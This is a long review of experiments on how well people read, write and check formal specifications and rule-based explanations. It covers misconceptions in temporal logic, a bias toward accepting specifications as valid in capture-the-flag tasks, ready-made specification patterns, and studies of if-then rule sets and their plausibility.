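People answered 98% of questions correctly when they knew that the "if" part of a rule was true. They answered 83% correctly when they knew that the "then" part was false and had to work out that the "if" part was false too. The two kinds of question with the answer "nothing" averaged 73% and 85%. The paper's list of averages gives the reactor kind the higher score, but according to its text and statistical model that kind was harder, so the labels were probably swapped. On some reactor questions, 45% of people drew the invalid conclusion.

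People with more experience of Z did better. In this experiment people also did better when a rule was about something realistic (90% correct) than when it was about colors and shapes (79%). But on many tasks in the other experiments, the abstract version was easier.

Two formulas with the same meaning can differ in how easily people use them. Vinter and colleagues give the example of a missile system with the rule "if the current position is not the target, the report is 'miss'". Anyone who sees the report "hit" should conclude that the missile is on target. The rule "if the report is 'hit', the current position is the target" is equivalent, since "hit" and "miss" are the only possible reports. The researchers' statistical model estimates that a novice has a 79% chance of reaching the right conclusion from the original rule and a 97% chance from the reworded one. These figures are rough,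 because the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in people's answers.

In *Formal Specification Comprehension* (2014), Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer gave 14 multiple-choice questions, with no time limit, to 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. The students answered 89% of the questions on mathematical symbols correctly and 79% of those on "if ... then". They got 83% right when there was a single "if ... then", but 66% when one "if ... then" contained another. They did worst, with 63% correct, on questions about operations whose specification does not cover every situation.

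Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer also asked which of several versions of a specification the students preferred. In one case the students preferred a version even though most were unsure what one of its symbols meant. Asking readers which notation they like is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it.

### Error rates in LTL

Greenman and colleagues tested how well people understood linear temporal logic (LTL) in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in a university logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. The researchers then chose the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions and put them to three other groups. Each person translated some formulas into English and some English sentences into LTL.

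| Round | Participants | Wrong, LTL to English | Wrong, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 4 | 11 students | 24% | 47% |

The researchers in round 3 had all encountered LTL before, and 22 of them worked at least partly in formal methods. They still got more than a quarter of the writing questions wrong. The students in round 4 explained their reasoning aloud, which helped distinguish slips from misconceptions.

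The error rates overstate how often people would go wrong on typical formulas of the same length, because the questions came from a pool selected for mistakes. But all the formulas were short, and specifications of real systems are usually longer.

In every round, participants made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. Part of the gap may come from the grading, since a vague English paraphrase can pass as correct, whereas a computer can compare a written formula with the right one on every possible trace. The English questions were also sometimes ambiguous. In round 2, 18 of the roughly 134 wrong formulas were right under an interpretation the researchers had not intended, such as taking "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must first be off. Even without those 18, about 40% of the answers would be wrong.

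A plausible explanation for the remaining gap is that a reader only has to recognize what each operator does, while a writer has to think of every operator the sentence needs, including those left implicit in English.

Greenman and colleagues also showed people a formula and a trace and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. They found signs of a misconception in 64 of 513 answers in round 2, and in only 4 of 116 answers from the researchers. So people can often apply a formula correctly to a given case and still fail to write one.

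### Two misconceptions on a trace

The most common misconception about single operators concerned "until". Take the formula Red U Blue and two traces of a panel of lights:

| State | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | red |
| 1 | red | red |
| 2 | red | red, blue |
| 3 and every later state | red | red |

Trace A violates Red U Blue because blue never comes on. Half of the students in round 2, 9 of the 11 in round 4 and two of the researchers treated "until" as if its second part never had to become true. Trace B satisfies the formula, but some people would reject it because they thought that red also had to go off when blue came on.

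When people wrote formulas, their most common error was to leave out "always". The vacuuming rule from the household robot shows the effect. Without its G, it reads

asleep → ¬vacuum

This version constrains only state 0. Nobody was asleep in state 0 on the second evening described earlier, so that evening satisfies the formula, even though somebody fell asleep in state 1 while the robot was running. In round 2, 47 of 285 written answers lacked an "always" somewhere, and so did 7 of the researchers' 58. Every writing question had at least one such answer.

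Readers made the opposite mistake. The formula Red → X X X Red means "if red is on in the first state, it is on in the fourth." Eight students in round 2 and four in round 4 read it as a rule about every state. So did four researchers, out of about 17 who would have seen the question, since each received a random three of the five reading questions. If a writer forgets the "always" and a reviewer reads it into the formula, they will agree on the wrong meaning, so review by a second person does not reliably catch this error.

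Another error fooled specialists as often as it fooled students. Asked to write "red is on in exactly one state", four researchers and fifteen students gave a formula like

F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red)

This formula means that at some point red is on and afterwards stays off. A trace in which red is on only in states 0, 2 and 4 satisfies it, because red stays off after state 4. The writers apparently expected "eventually" to refer to the first time red comes on, an assumption Greenman and colleagues also found in a published robotics paper. A correct formula is F Red ∧ G(Red → X G ¬Red), which requires red to stay off after every state in which it is on.

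Replacing symbols with English words can introduce new errors. The students in round 2 used Electrum, a version of LTL in which the operator X was then written as "after". Some of them wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one might in English, although the operator takes only one formula. The tool accepted this because it treated the space before "after" as an "and". Greenman and colleagues reported the problem to the board of Alloy, the modeling language Electrum is built on, and the board agreed to change the rule about spaces. In round 4 the researchers renamed the operator "next_state" and found some evidence that this helped.

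### Finite traces and the LTL tutor

The questions above assume that traces go on forever, but records of real systems end. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, in *Little Tricky Logics*, extended the project to LTL on finite traces and collected 18 responses to a new quiz. One of its formulas is

G(Red → X(¬Red ∧ X Red))

On an infinite trace, this means that whenever red is on, it goes off in the next state and comes on again in the one after. On a finite trace, it means that red is never on, because every state with red on would require another two steps later, and the trace could never end. A reader who has correctly learned the infinite-trace meaning can therefore misread the same formula when it applies to a robot's log, which is finite.

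Greenman and colleagues also offer a free online LTL tutor. They cite education research which found that just telling learners the right answer is unlikely to remove a misconception, and that active exercises work better. Giving people the published test questions before and after they use the tutor would directly measure what they learn from it.

### Ready-made patterns

Another remedy is to spare people the operators. In the late 1990s, Dwyer and colleagues collected temporal requirements that recur in specifications and gave each a fixed wording. Software can translate these property specification patterns into LTL:

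| Pattern | LTL |
|---|---|
| a never occurs | G ¬a |
| a occurs | F a |
| a leads to b | G(a → F b) |
| a precedes b | (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b |

The pattern "a leads to b" includes the "always" that Greenman's participants often forgot. The pattern "a precedes b" uses the weak form of "until", so the rule holds even if neither event happens. A user can also limit a pattern to part of a trace, such as the time after some event.

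*Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language and property specification patterns* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized experiment in which each of 215 computer science students in Vienna used either these patterns, raw LTL or an event processing language. A rule in the event processing language has a starting verdict, such as "satisfied", and a list of event sequences that change it. For example, signing a loan contract before anyone has evaluated the risk might change the verdict to "violated".

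The students received an introduction to their assigned language a week in advance and could consult it during the test. They then had 90 minutes to formalize five sets of rules from banking, medicine and construction. One of them requires a certified renovator to be present during all cleaning work once someone has found lead contamination. Three of the researchers independently graded every answer, with separate scores for correct form and correct meaning. The average scores for meaning were as follows:

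| Participants | LTL | Event language | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students with at least a year of work experience | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Answers could earn partial credit, so these figures are not shares of fully correct rules. The difference between LTL and patterns was large. A randomly chosen bachelor's student who used patterns would outscore one who used LTL about 84% of the time. Among master's students, the small difference between patterns and the event language was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded three of the 20 master's students in the pattern group, two for not using the patterns and one for coming unprepared. If all three had scored zero, the average for patterns would have been about 40%, still above LTL.

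Scores for correct form were much higher than scores for correct meaning. Bachelor's students averaged 57% for form in LTL, twice their score for meaning, but a computer rejects only mistakes of form.

People did not reliably notice their mistakes in meaning either. When the researchers asked the master's students whether their answers were correct, agreement was about the same for LTL (46%) and the event language (44%), although the LTL group scored 19 points lower for meaning.

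The paper itself contains an example of how easily this happens. For the requirement that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened, Czepa and colleagues give the formula

¬activity2 U activity1

and call it correct in form and meaning. But if neither activity ever takes place, the English sentence is satisfied and the formula is violated. The weak "until" in the "precedes" pattern avoids the problem.

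Patterns also help with reading. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two experiments in which a total of 216 participants judged the truth value of existing specifications on given traces. The patterns were easier to understand than the event language, which was easier than LTL. Novices and more advanced students did about equally well at this task, so the master's students' advantage over the bachelor's students in the event language appeared only in writing.

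### Formal rules that look like English

Unlike those experiments, one by Czepa, Tran and colleagues compared formal languages with plain English (*On the Understandability of Semantic Constraints for Behavioral Software Architecture Compliance*). They gave each of 190 students four rules about how parts of a program should interact, written in English, in temporal patterns or in a cause-and-effect language based on event processing. For each rule, the student judged whether it allowed each of four event logs.

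On average, students answered 73% of the questions correctly for English, 77% for the cause-and-effect language and 79% for the patterns. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results suggest that students with only a short introduction read the patterns about as well as English, and the patterns have the advantage that software can check them. The experiment did not include raw LTL, so it provides no evidence about how well people read it. The rules also described well-known software designs, so some students may have recognized the design instead of working out the rule. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so scores in the seventies show less understanding than they appear to.

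English-like patterns have formal meanings, so a reader's natural interpretation of the words may not be the official one. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, using HanforPL, a language for engineering requirements. They analyzed answers from 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. Each person saw 17 patterns, such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", and judged four timing diagrams for each. A computer had determined the correct answers.

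The 26 people with no training in HanforPL answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the 10 with training answered 79% correctly, a difference that was not statistically significant. The survey concentrated on phrases that the researchers suspected were ambiguous, so people would probably do better on the patterns that engineers use most. People gave correct answers 99% of the time for the simplest pattern, "R holds".

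On some questions, however, people did far worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Patterns that begin "once R becomes satisfied" apply only when R changes from false to true within the diagram. When R was true from the start, between 11% and 17% of answers were correct. These scores are too low to come from guessing, so the readers shared a wrong interpretation. They had apparently imagined an earlier moment when R was still false.

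People again had trouble with "if ... then". The pattern "if R holds, then S holds as well" allows S to hold without R, but 36% of people took this for a violation in one of the diagrams. Many also rejected diagrams in which R and S began at the same moment, although "after at most 1 second" allows this, probably because they expected a cause to come before its effect.

In one case the designers of the language had made the mistake. "R holds after at most 2 seconds" officially means that R must then hold permanently, but the same wording about S after an "if" means that S only has to hold for a while. Henkel and colleagues noticed this while preparing the survey and left it in to see how people would respond. About 90% of answers matched the official meaning after an "if", but only 53% did in the simple pattern, where they propose adding the word "persistently". Each pattern needs to be repaired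 only once, whereas anyone writing a raw formula can make the same mistake again.

### Who took part

Most of these results come from students. Greenman's three student groups took the same course with the same instructor, so some of their errors may reflect how that course explained LTL. Several of the studies cite Kitchenham and colleagues, who argue that software engineering students are reasonable stand-ins for novice engineers. Students are less suitable as stand-ins for experts with years of practice or for members of the public without any.

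Practice with software in general does not seem to help much. In the experiment on writing rules, students with at least a year of work experience scored 31% in LTL, hardly better than the bachelor's students. Training in logic matters more. In Henkel's survey, people's ratings of their own experience with formal logic correlated strongly with their scores (0.65), while the correlation for experience in requirements engineering was weak (0.23) and not statistically significant. Greenman's participants worked without a checking tool. Engineers who also use one every day might do better than any of these groups, because counterexamples could reveal some of their mistakes.

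The owner of a household robot would have neither training in logic nor the tool. The most similar participants in these experiments were the six people in Henkel's survey with little or no training in logic, and even they came mostly from technical fields. Only one of the six correctly accepted the diagram in which S held without R. In another question, a pattern required that "T holds afterwards". This means that T only has to hold for some time, but all six thought T must hold from then on.

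## Experiments on checking a machine's behavior from its specification

People who oversee a machine usually have to decide in advance whether every behavior its specification allows would be acceptable, rather than judge one finished trace. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested people on this task in two experiments with signal temporal logic (STL). In both, people made too many mistakes for their judgment alone to be reliable.

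### A small version of the task

In this simplified puzzle, a blue robot (B) has to reach a flag (*) while avoiding a red opponent (R) that never moves.

```
row 3     .   .   .   .
row 2     .   R   .   .
row 1     B   .   .   *
column    1   2   3   4
```

At each step the robot moves one square up, down, left or right, or waits. It wins if it reaches the flag by step 7 without ever entering R's square. Its plan must satisfy this specification:

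F[0,7] (column = 4 ∧ row = 1) ∧ G[0,2] (row = 1)

In English, the specification is "at some step from 0 to 7 the robot is on the flag, and at every step from 0 to 2 it is in the bottom row." Does every plan that satisfies the specification win?

The correct answer is no, because the robot can satisfy the specification and still lose. It could wait for two steps, move up to row 2 at step 3, enter R's square at step 4 and arrive at the flag at step 7. The direct route along the bottom row takes three steps and wins, so someone who considers only that route may answer yes.

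Two small changes to the specification give the other two possible answers. If the robot has to stay in the bottom row from step 0 to step 7, every plan that satisfies the specification wins, because R is not in that row. If the robot has to reach the flag by step 2, no plan satisfies the specification, because the flag is three moves away. Siu and colleagues asked people to choose among three answers: valid, invalid because some plan loses, or invalid because no plan is possible.

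### Capture the flag in three formats

In the full game, a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home, in some cases past stationary red opponents. The 62 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal methods groups to recruit experts. Everyone learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each person then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60, and earned more for each correct answer.

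Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, which turn each basic condition into a yes-or-no question. In indented English, the specification in the puzzle would look something like this:

```
all of the following:
    at some step from 0 to 7:
        column = 4 and row = 1
    at every step from 0 to 2:
        row = 1
```

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would score about 50%.

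Participants preferred the English version, and several said that spelling out the symbols' meanings helped, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the main reason for the errors.

The complexity of a specification had no detectable effect either, although people tended to make slightly more errors on complex ones. The specifications varied little in complexity, from 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph and much shorter than those of any real system.

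### The bias toward answering "valid"

People were right much more often than wrong when the specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed the blue team to lose.

Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the puzzle, such a person would notice the route along the bottom row and answer "valid". But one winning plan shows only that winning is possible, and the specification is invalid if even one plan loses. The researchers also cite psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the extra effort.

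They found a weaker sign of the same bias when they reanalyzed the answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected about single traces in LTL. People were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except one, which concerned traces that violated the formula.

This bias is particularly harmful in safety work because wrongly accepting a bad specification lets the machine do what the review was supposed to prevent, whereas wrongly rejecting a good one causes a delay.

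### Experts were confident whether right or wrong

Participants rated their familiarity with formal methods out of 5, and the researchers lowered the ratings of those whose written explanations showed that they misunderstood the term. The thirteen participants whose ratings were then at least 4 counted as familiar. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28).

These experts were very confident in their answers, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. A manager therefore could not use an expert's confidence to decide which judgments to recheck. With only 13 experts, however, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

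In partial defense of the experts, Siu and colleagues note that specialists in formal methods usually work with specifications through software and seldom check them by hand, so the task was new to them too. The researchers suspect that experience looking for ways to break rules, as auditors do, may help more than experience writing them.

### Building example paths

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them work through more examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a simpler game. One robot had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as "valid" or "invalid".

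One group only gave its judgments. The other two first had to construct paths on the screen. They needed three winning paths that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked every path and rejected any that violated the specification, while the other group received no feedback.

| Group | People | Excluded | Average accuracy | Average time |
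|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Built paths, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Built paths, automatic feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Building paths roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The table covers only 51 people because the researchers separately analyzed the sessions of the other four, who explained their reasoning aloud.

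Hurley and colleagues excluded another eight people who seemed to have given up. They set the criteria after seeing how people behaved. In the group that only judged, they excluded anyone who averaged less than a minute per question. In the other groups, the limit was two minutes, and they also excluded people who submitted nonsensical paths or gave up on at least three questions. Excluding people who were not trying is reasonable, but it removed almost a quarter of the group that only judged and only one of the 16 people who received feedback, so the remaining groups may have differed in motivation.

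In the group with feedback, participants could give up on a question and guess the answer after three rejected paths in a row. The researchers counted every guess as wrong. Participants guessed on eight of 160 questions, so this lowered the group's score by at most about five percentage points.

The paper's comparison of accuracy across the three groups contains a statistical error. The paper reports F(2, 42) = 0.0804 and p = 0.453, as does the preprint, but an F of 0.0804 would give a p of about 0.92. The decimal point in F may be misplaced, since a p of 0.453 would fit an F of about 0.80. The 42 degrees of freedom also imply 45 participants, but the table leaves 43. None of these corrections would make the difference significant.

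The groups were so small that there could be a real effect even though the result was not significant. Based on the averages and standard deviations, building paths with feedback could have made people anywhere from about 6 points less accurate to 16 points more accurate than judging alone.

### How a correct example can mislead

The exercise may have failed because many of the paths violated the specification. Of the paths built without feedback, 34% did, although the instructions asked for paths that satisfied it. Some were off by one step, and others ignored whole clauses. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths.

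When a specification was valid, people who answered correctly had more often built paths that satisfied it, but when it was invalid, people who answered incorrectly had done so more often. In the puzzle, for example, someone could build three paths along the bottom row that differ only in when the robot waits. All three satisfy the specification and win, so the person wrongly answers "valid". Other people correctly answered "invalid" but supported the answer with a losing path that the specification forbids.

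One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get tagged and ask whether the rules would prevent it. If so, they checked whether the robot could still fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues recommend training people to search for such cases, and suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose work already involves finding them.

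This experiment found no significant bias toward "valid". The groups that built paths had to build three to answer "valid" but only one to answer "invalid", which may have counteracted the bias. That difference cannot explain why the people who only judged showed no significant bias, but only 13 of them remained after exclusions. The experiment also included few experts, and familiarity with formal methods did not significantly predict accuracy.

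### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

Accuracy over all three groups averaged 65% in the second experiment, compared with 45% in the first. The 20-point difference can't be read as improvement, because the second experiment was easier to score well on. Guessing gives 33% with the first experiment's three options and 50% with the second's two. A person who recognized that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit in the first experiment, but would have earned full credit in the second.

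A common correction for guessing rescales scores so that chance performance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. On this scale, the first group scored 18% and the second 30%. But the correction assumes that people who do not know the answer choose evenly among the options, and the bias toward "valid" suggests that they did not.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. The second game had simpler rules, and its specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of logical symbols, but they were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols by the researchers' measure. The second experiment also excluded people who gave up.

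### Objections to the experiments

One objection to these experiments is that participants had at most an hour or so of practice, and people aren't expected to read a contract or a circuit diagram well after one lesson. Both teams acknowledge this. Siu and colleagues say that everyone in their experiment was effectively new to the task. Hurley and colleagues note that most evidence for learning through activities comes from courses lasting a semester or more, and they call for studies with several sessions. The objection is weaker where a company expects ordinary customers to reprogram their own robots, because few of them will take a course.

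The games were also artificial. The researchers used winning as an exact stand-in for aims that are harder to define, such as watching out for cyclists. Hurley and colleagues argue that people who cannot check a specification against a simple aim will probably do worse with a complicated one. That does not necessarily follow, because a driver knows a great deal about cyclists and might notice an omission in a traffic rule more easily than a gap in a list of coordinates.

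The choice of vocabulary also made the task harder. Hurley and colleagues stated every rule in terms of fixed positions, because rules about distances would have made the answers too easy. In the puzzle, a specification using distances could say that the robot reaches distance 0 from the flag by step 7 and always stays more than 0 squares from R, which obviously guarantees a win. Kambhampati and colleagues argue for using symbols that people already understand, which implies that specifications using distances would be easier to check, but neither experiment tested this.

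However, people hardly need to check a specification that states the goal this directly, because software can prove that the robot will meet the goal. Human checks are needed when nobody has formalized the goal, in which case the specification can only describe it indirectly. The experiments provide evidence about that situation, but not about how often it arises in practice.

Neither experiment had a group predict the robot's behavior from something other than a formal specification, such as a neural network, video or an ordinary description. The indented English was a piece-by-piece translation of each formula, not the way a person would explain a plan. Thinking through every possible plan is hard for anyone, and other formats might have produced even lower scores. The results count against the claim that an exact specification is enough for a person to check a machine, but they do not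 show that some other format would work better.

Siu told MIT News that the result was "bad news" for claims of interpretability, but that researchers should not give up on explaining systems through formal specifications. He said they should put more work into how they present the specifications and how people use them.

### Later evidence on the proposed remedies

Siu and colleagues proposed three changes to how people check specifications. People could choose the valid specification from several instead of accepting or rejecting a single one, they could see example behavior next to the rules, or software could rewrite the rules in an equivalent form that is easier to use. Hurley and colleagues added that software could use STL's robustness score to find and show behavior that only just satisfies a specification. Losing plans may be more common among such cases. The closest experiments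 of 2025 and 2026 test parts of this advice on different tasks.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found the same bias toward accepting what one is shown. They tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. The programmers read short functions with assertions written by a language model and judged whether each assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

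One function returns the values that two lists have in common, without duplicates. An incorrect assertion for it required duplicates in the result whenever the first list contained them. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it. This bias toward accepting assertions did not appear for a function that matches parentheses, where most people rejected both the incorrect assertion and the correct one.

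Adding an explanation in English did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of the assertion's meaning led to lower accuracy than exact ones, and made people more confident than no explanation did. Attaching a language model's summary to each formula could have the same effect if the summary is incomplete.

An incorrect assertion in this experiment is too strict, because it rejects some correct results, whereas a specification that lets the blue team lose in capture the flag is too permissive. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described its function, a judgment closer to the one in capture the flag. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the assertion could detect.

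Some evidence supports training people with examples of mistakes. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), participants learned how robots behave in small grid worlds, and those who watched incorrect demonstrations and explained their reasoning remembered the robot's behavior better over time. But they were learning to predict what one robot would do, which is easier than working out everything a set of rules permits.

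Another approach is to let people show what they want instead of writing it down. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants specified how to arrange objects, both in a formal language and by demonstration. They tended to disagree that their written specifications captured what they intended. The specifications that software inferred from their demonstrations were much closer to the reference specification than the handwritten ones were. The inferred versions scored between 0.74 and 1 on each of the reference's 12 component formulas, while the handwritten ones scored 0.09 or less on six of them. A person who relies on an inferred specification still has to trust the software or check the result.

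The most encouraging results come from *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), which combines formal statements with examples of behavior. It lets a user ask for video clips of a simulated self-driving car. The user picks a starting situation, a final situation and a condition in between from menus, and the software turns these choices into an LTL formula and finds clips that satisfy it. After about ten minutes of training, 38 people with no background in logic answered six questions that involved matching such queries to clips or English descriptions. On four of the questions, about 90% of participants picked the correct answer from four options. Most mistakes came from misunderstanding the condition in between or confusing "behind" with "in front of".

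In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for the situation that made a faulty car start trying to hit other cars. Four of the eight who could search for clips identified it exactly, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection. The groups are too small to establish an advantage, but the searchers could look for cases that would prove them wrong, which the fixed selection did not allow. Six of the eight searchers revised their first guess, compared with one of the other five students.

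These users had a more limited task than the capture-the-flag players. Amitai and colleagues' software searches recorded driving, so it can show only faults that occurred in the recordings. A person judging a specification also has to consider behavior that the rules would allow but the machine has never shown.

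## Experiments on if-then rules and logic programs as explanations

People reading if-then rules usually have an easier task than the capture-the-flag players, because they can apply the rules to one case at a time without imagining every plan the rules allow. Some experiments have tested whether people can use rules to predict a model's output. Others have taught people rules and measured whether they then did a task better themselves.

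### Applying a rule set to one case

The most systematic experiments on rule sets concerned the tastes of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A small version of the task looks like this:

```
coughing or checking the news  -> windy
weekend and windy              -> fruit and grains
weekday and windy              -> vegetables or dairy
```

Suppose an alien is coughing on a weekend. A reader might have to predict what the machine will recommend (fruit and grains), verify that a meal of apples and rice fits the rules, or answer a what-if question, such as whether the same meal would still fit on a weekday (it would not).

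Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested verification only. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of 452. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, added the other two tasks, recruited 900 people and analyzed 367. Both teams wrote the rule sets by hand so that they could vary one feature at a time, and both ran a second version with medicines instead of meals. The table gives their estimates of how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

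| Change to the rule set | Meals, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Meals, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept, such as "windy" | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

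New concepts slowed people down far more than extra lines did. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made little difference, and only one of the four estimated effects was statistically significant. The 2019 paper is inconsistent about the effect of extra lines. Its text reports a significant effect only for meals, but its table shows stronger evidence for medicines. The estimates for meals and medicines are nearly the same.

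The effects on accuracy were weaker. In the 2018 experiment with medicines, people made significantly more mistakes on longer rule sets, but significantly fewer when there were more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully. In 2019, none of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Both teams had told people to put accuracy before speed, so most of the difficulty probably showed up as longer response times.

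The kind of question affected accuracy more than the form of the rules did. What-if questions took people 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and people got them wrong more often. In the 2019 experiment on length that used medicines, the odds of a right answer to a what-if question were about a quarter of the odds for a prediction. At that ratio, someone who got 95% of the predictions right would get about 82% of the what-if questions right. This is a problem for people who want to contest a decision, because they usually need to know what would have changed it.

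These results describe people who could already use a rule set. Everyone had two attempts at a short set of practice questions, and the researchers excluded anyone who never got a whole set right. In 2019 they excluded about 59% of those recruited. Lage and colleagues say that a substantial proportion of these people were rushing to collect their payment, but the others may have found the rules too hard.

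### When a name makes a rule harder to use

People answered about 8 to 15 seconds faster with rules that had a concept written out than with rules that used a name for it, even though the lines were longer. For example, once "windy" is defined, "weekend and (coughing or checking the news)" can be shortened to "weekend and windy". Both teams had expected naming a concept to help. In 2018, people also tended to rate the written-out versions more highly.

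When a concept is named, a reader who sees that the alien is coughing has to find the definition, remember the name and then look for the rule that uses it. If the concept is written out, the word "coughing" is already in the relevant rule. The names in the 2019 experiment also saved little space, because each appeared only twice outside its definition. A name that replaced a long condition in twenty rules might be worth learning.

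The result is consistent with Kambhampati and colleagues' advice to use symbols that people already understand. "Windy" is a familiar word, but its definition here was arbitrary, so readers had to ignore its usual meaning. The experiments show that it is harder for people to use a definition while they are still learning it.

### Ordered and unordered rules

A reader who finds the rule that fits a case can ignore the other rules in an unordered rule set, but must also check the earlier ones in an ordered rule list. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this difference in 2016 and, according to Narayanan and colleagues, found that people described the boundaries between a model's decisions faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists.

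For example, the last rule in the list for predicting reoffending applies to people with more than three prior offenses, so to know whom it covers, a reader has to exclude everyone already covered by an earlier rule. An unordered set doesn't require this step, but readers have to know how conflicts between rules are resolved.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

Designers of rule-learning software commonly treat short rules as more interpretable. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguished being able to apply a rule from finding it plausible, and tested plausibility. In one of their examples, from a well-known mushroom dataset, the rule "if it smells foul, it is poisonous" covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A rule with five conditions, about the veil, gills, bruising, ring and stalk, covers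 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and also no edible ones. The longer rule is harder to apply but may look better supported.

In the main experiment, people recruited online compared 158 pairs of rules and said which rule in each was more plausible. The rules in a pair covered about the same number of cases but usually differed in length. The researchers collected 1,002 judgments on four subjects. The correlations below would be positive if people preferred longer rules and negative if they preferred shorter ones:

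| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation of length with plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Movie ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

People preferred longer rules on two of the topics and did not prefer shorter rules on any of the others. The mushroom result depends on only ten pairs of rules, so it could partly reflect the content of those particular rules.

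The preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". In "she invited friends and colleagues", "and" widens the group, but in a rule each extra "and" narrows it. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment on cities and mushrooms with extra screening questions, in which one rule contained conditions that could not both be true. The share of people who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (0.28), so misreading "and" can explain only part of the preference.

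Readers can also be misled by the numbers attached to a rule. In a third experiment, people saw how many movies each rule applied to and how often it was right. One rule was right for 52% of 995 movies, and another for 53% of 55. Because the second sample is so small, its percentage could easily be off by seven points in either direction, while the first is accurate to within about two. People tended to favor the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of movies had no detectable effect on their preference.

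Earlier studies reviewed by Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that readers' prior knowledge matters. In one, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was labor relations, which they were expected to know, and smaller models easier when it was contact lenses. In another, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

A convincing explanation can do harm if the prediction is wrong. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of software that advises clinicians, in which very detailed explanations increased clinicians' trust but also made them rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but reduced trust.

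### Rules compared with weights

The main alternative to rules in simple explanations is a list of weights. The reader multiplies each feature of a case by its weight and adds the results, and the sign of the total gives the prediction. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two with 340 people recruited online. Another 300 were excluded because they failed questions about how the explanations worked. The rules formed a decision tree with at most two or three tests per case, and the weights covered three or six features. Some participants saw only rules, some only weights and some a mixture.

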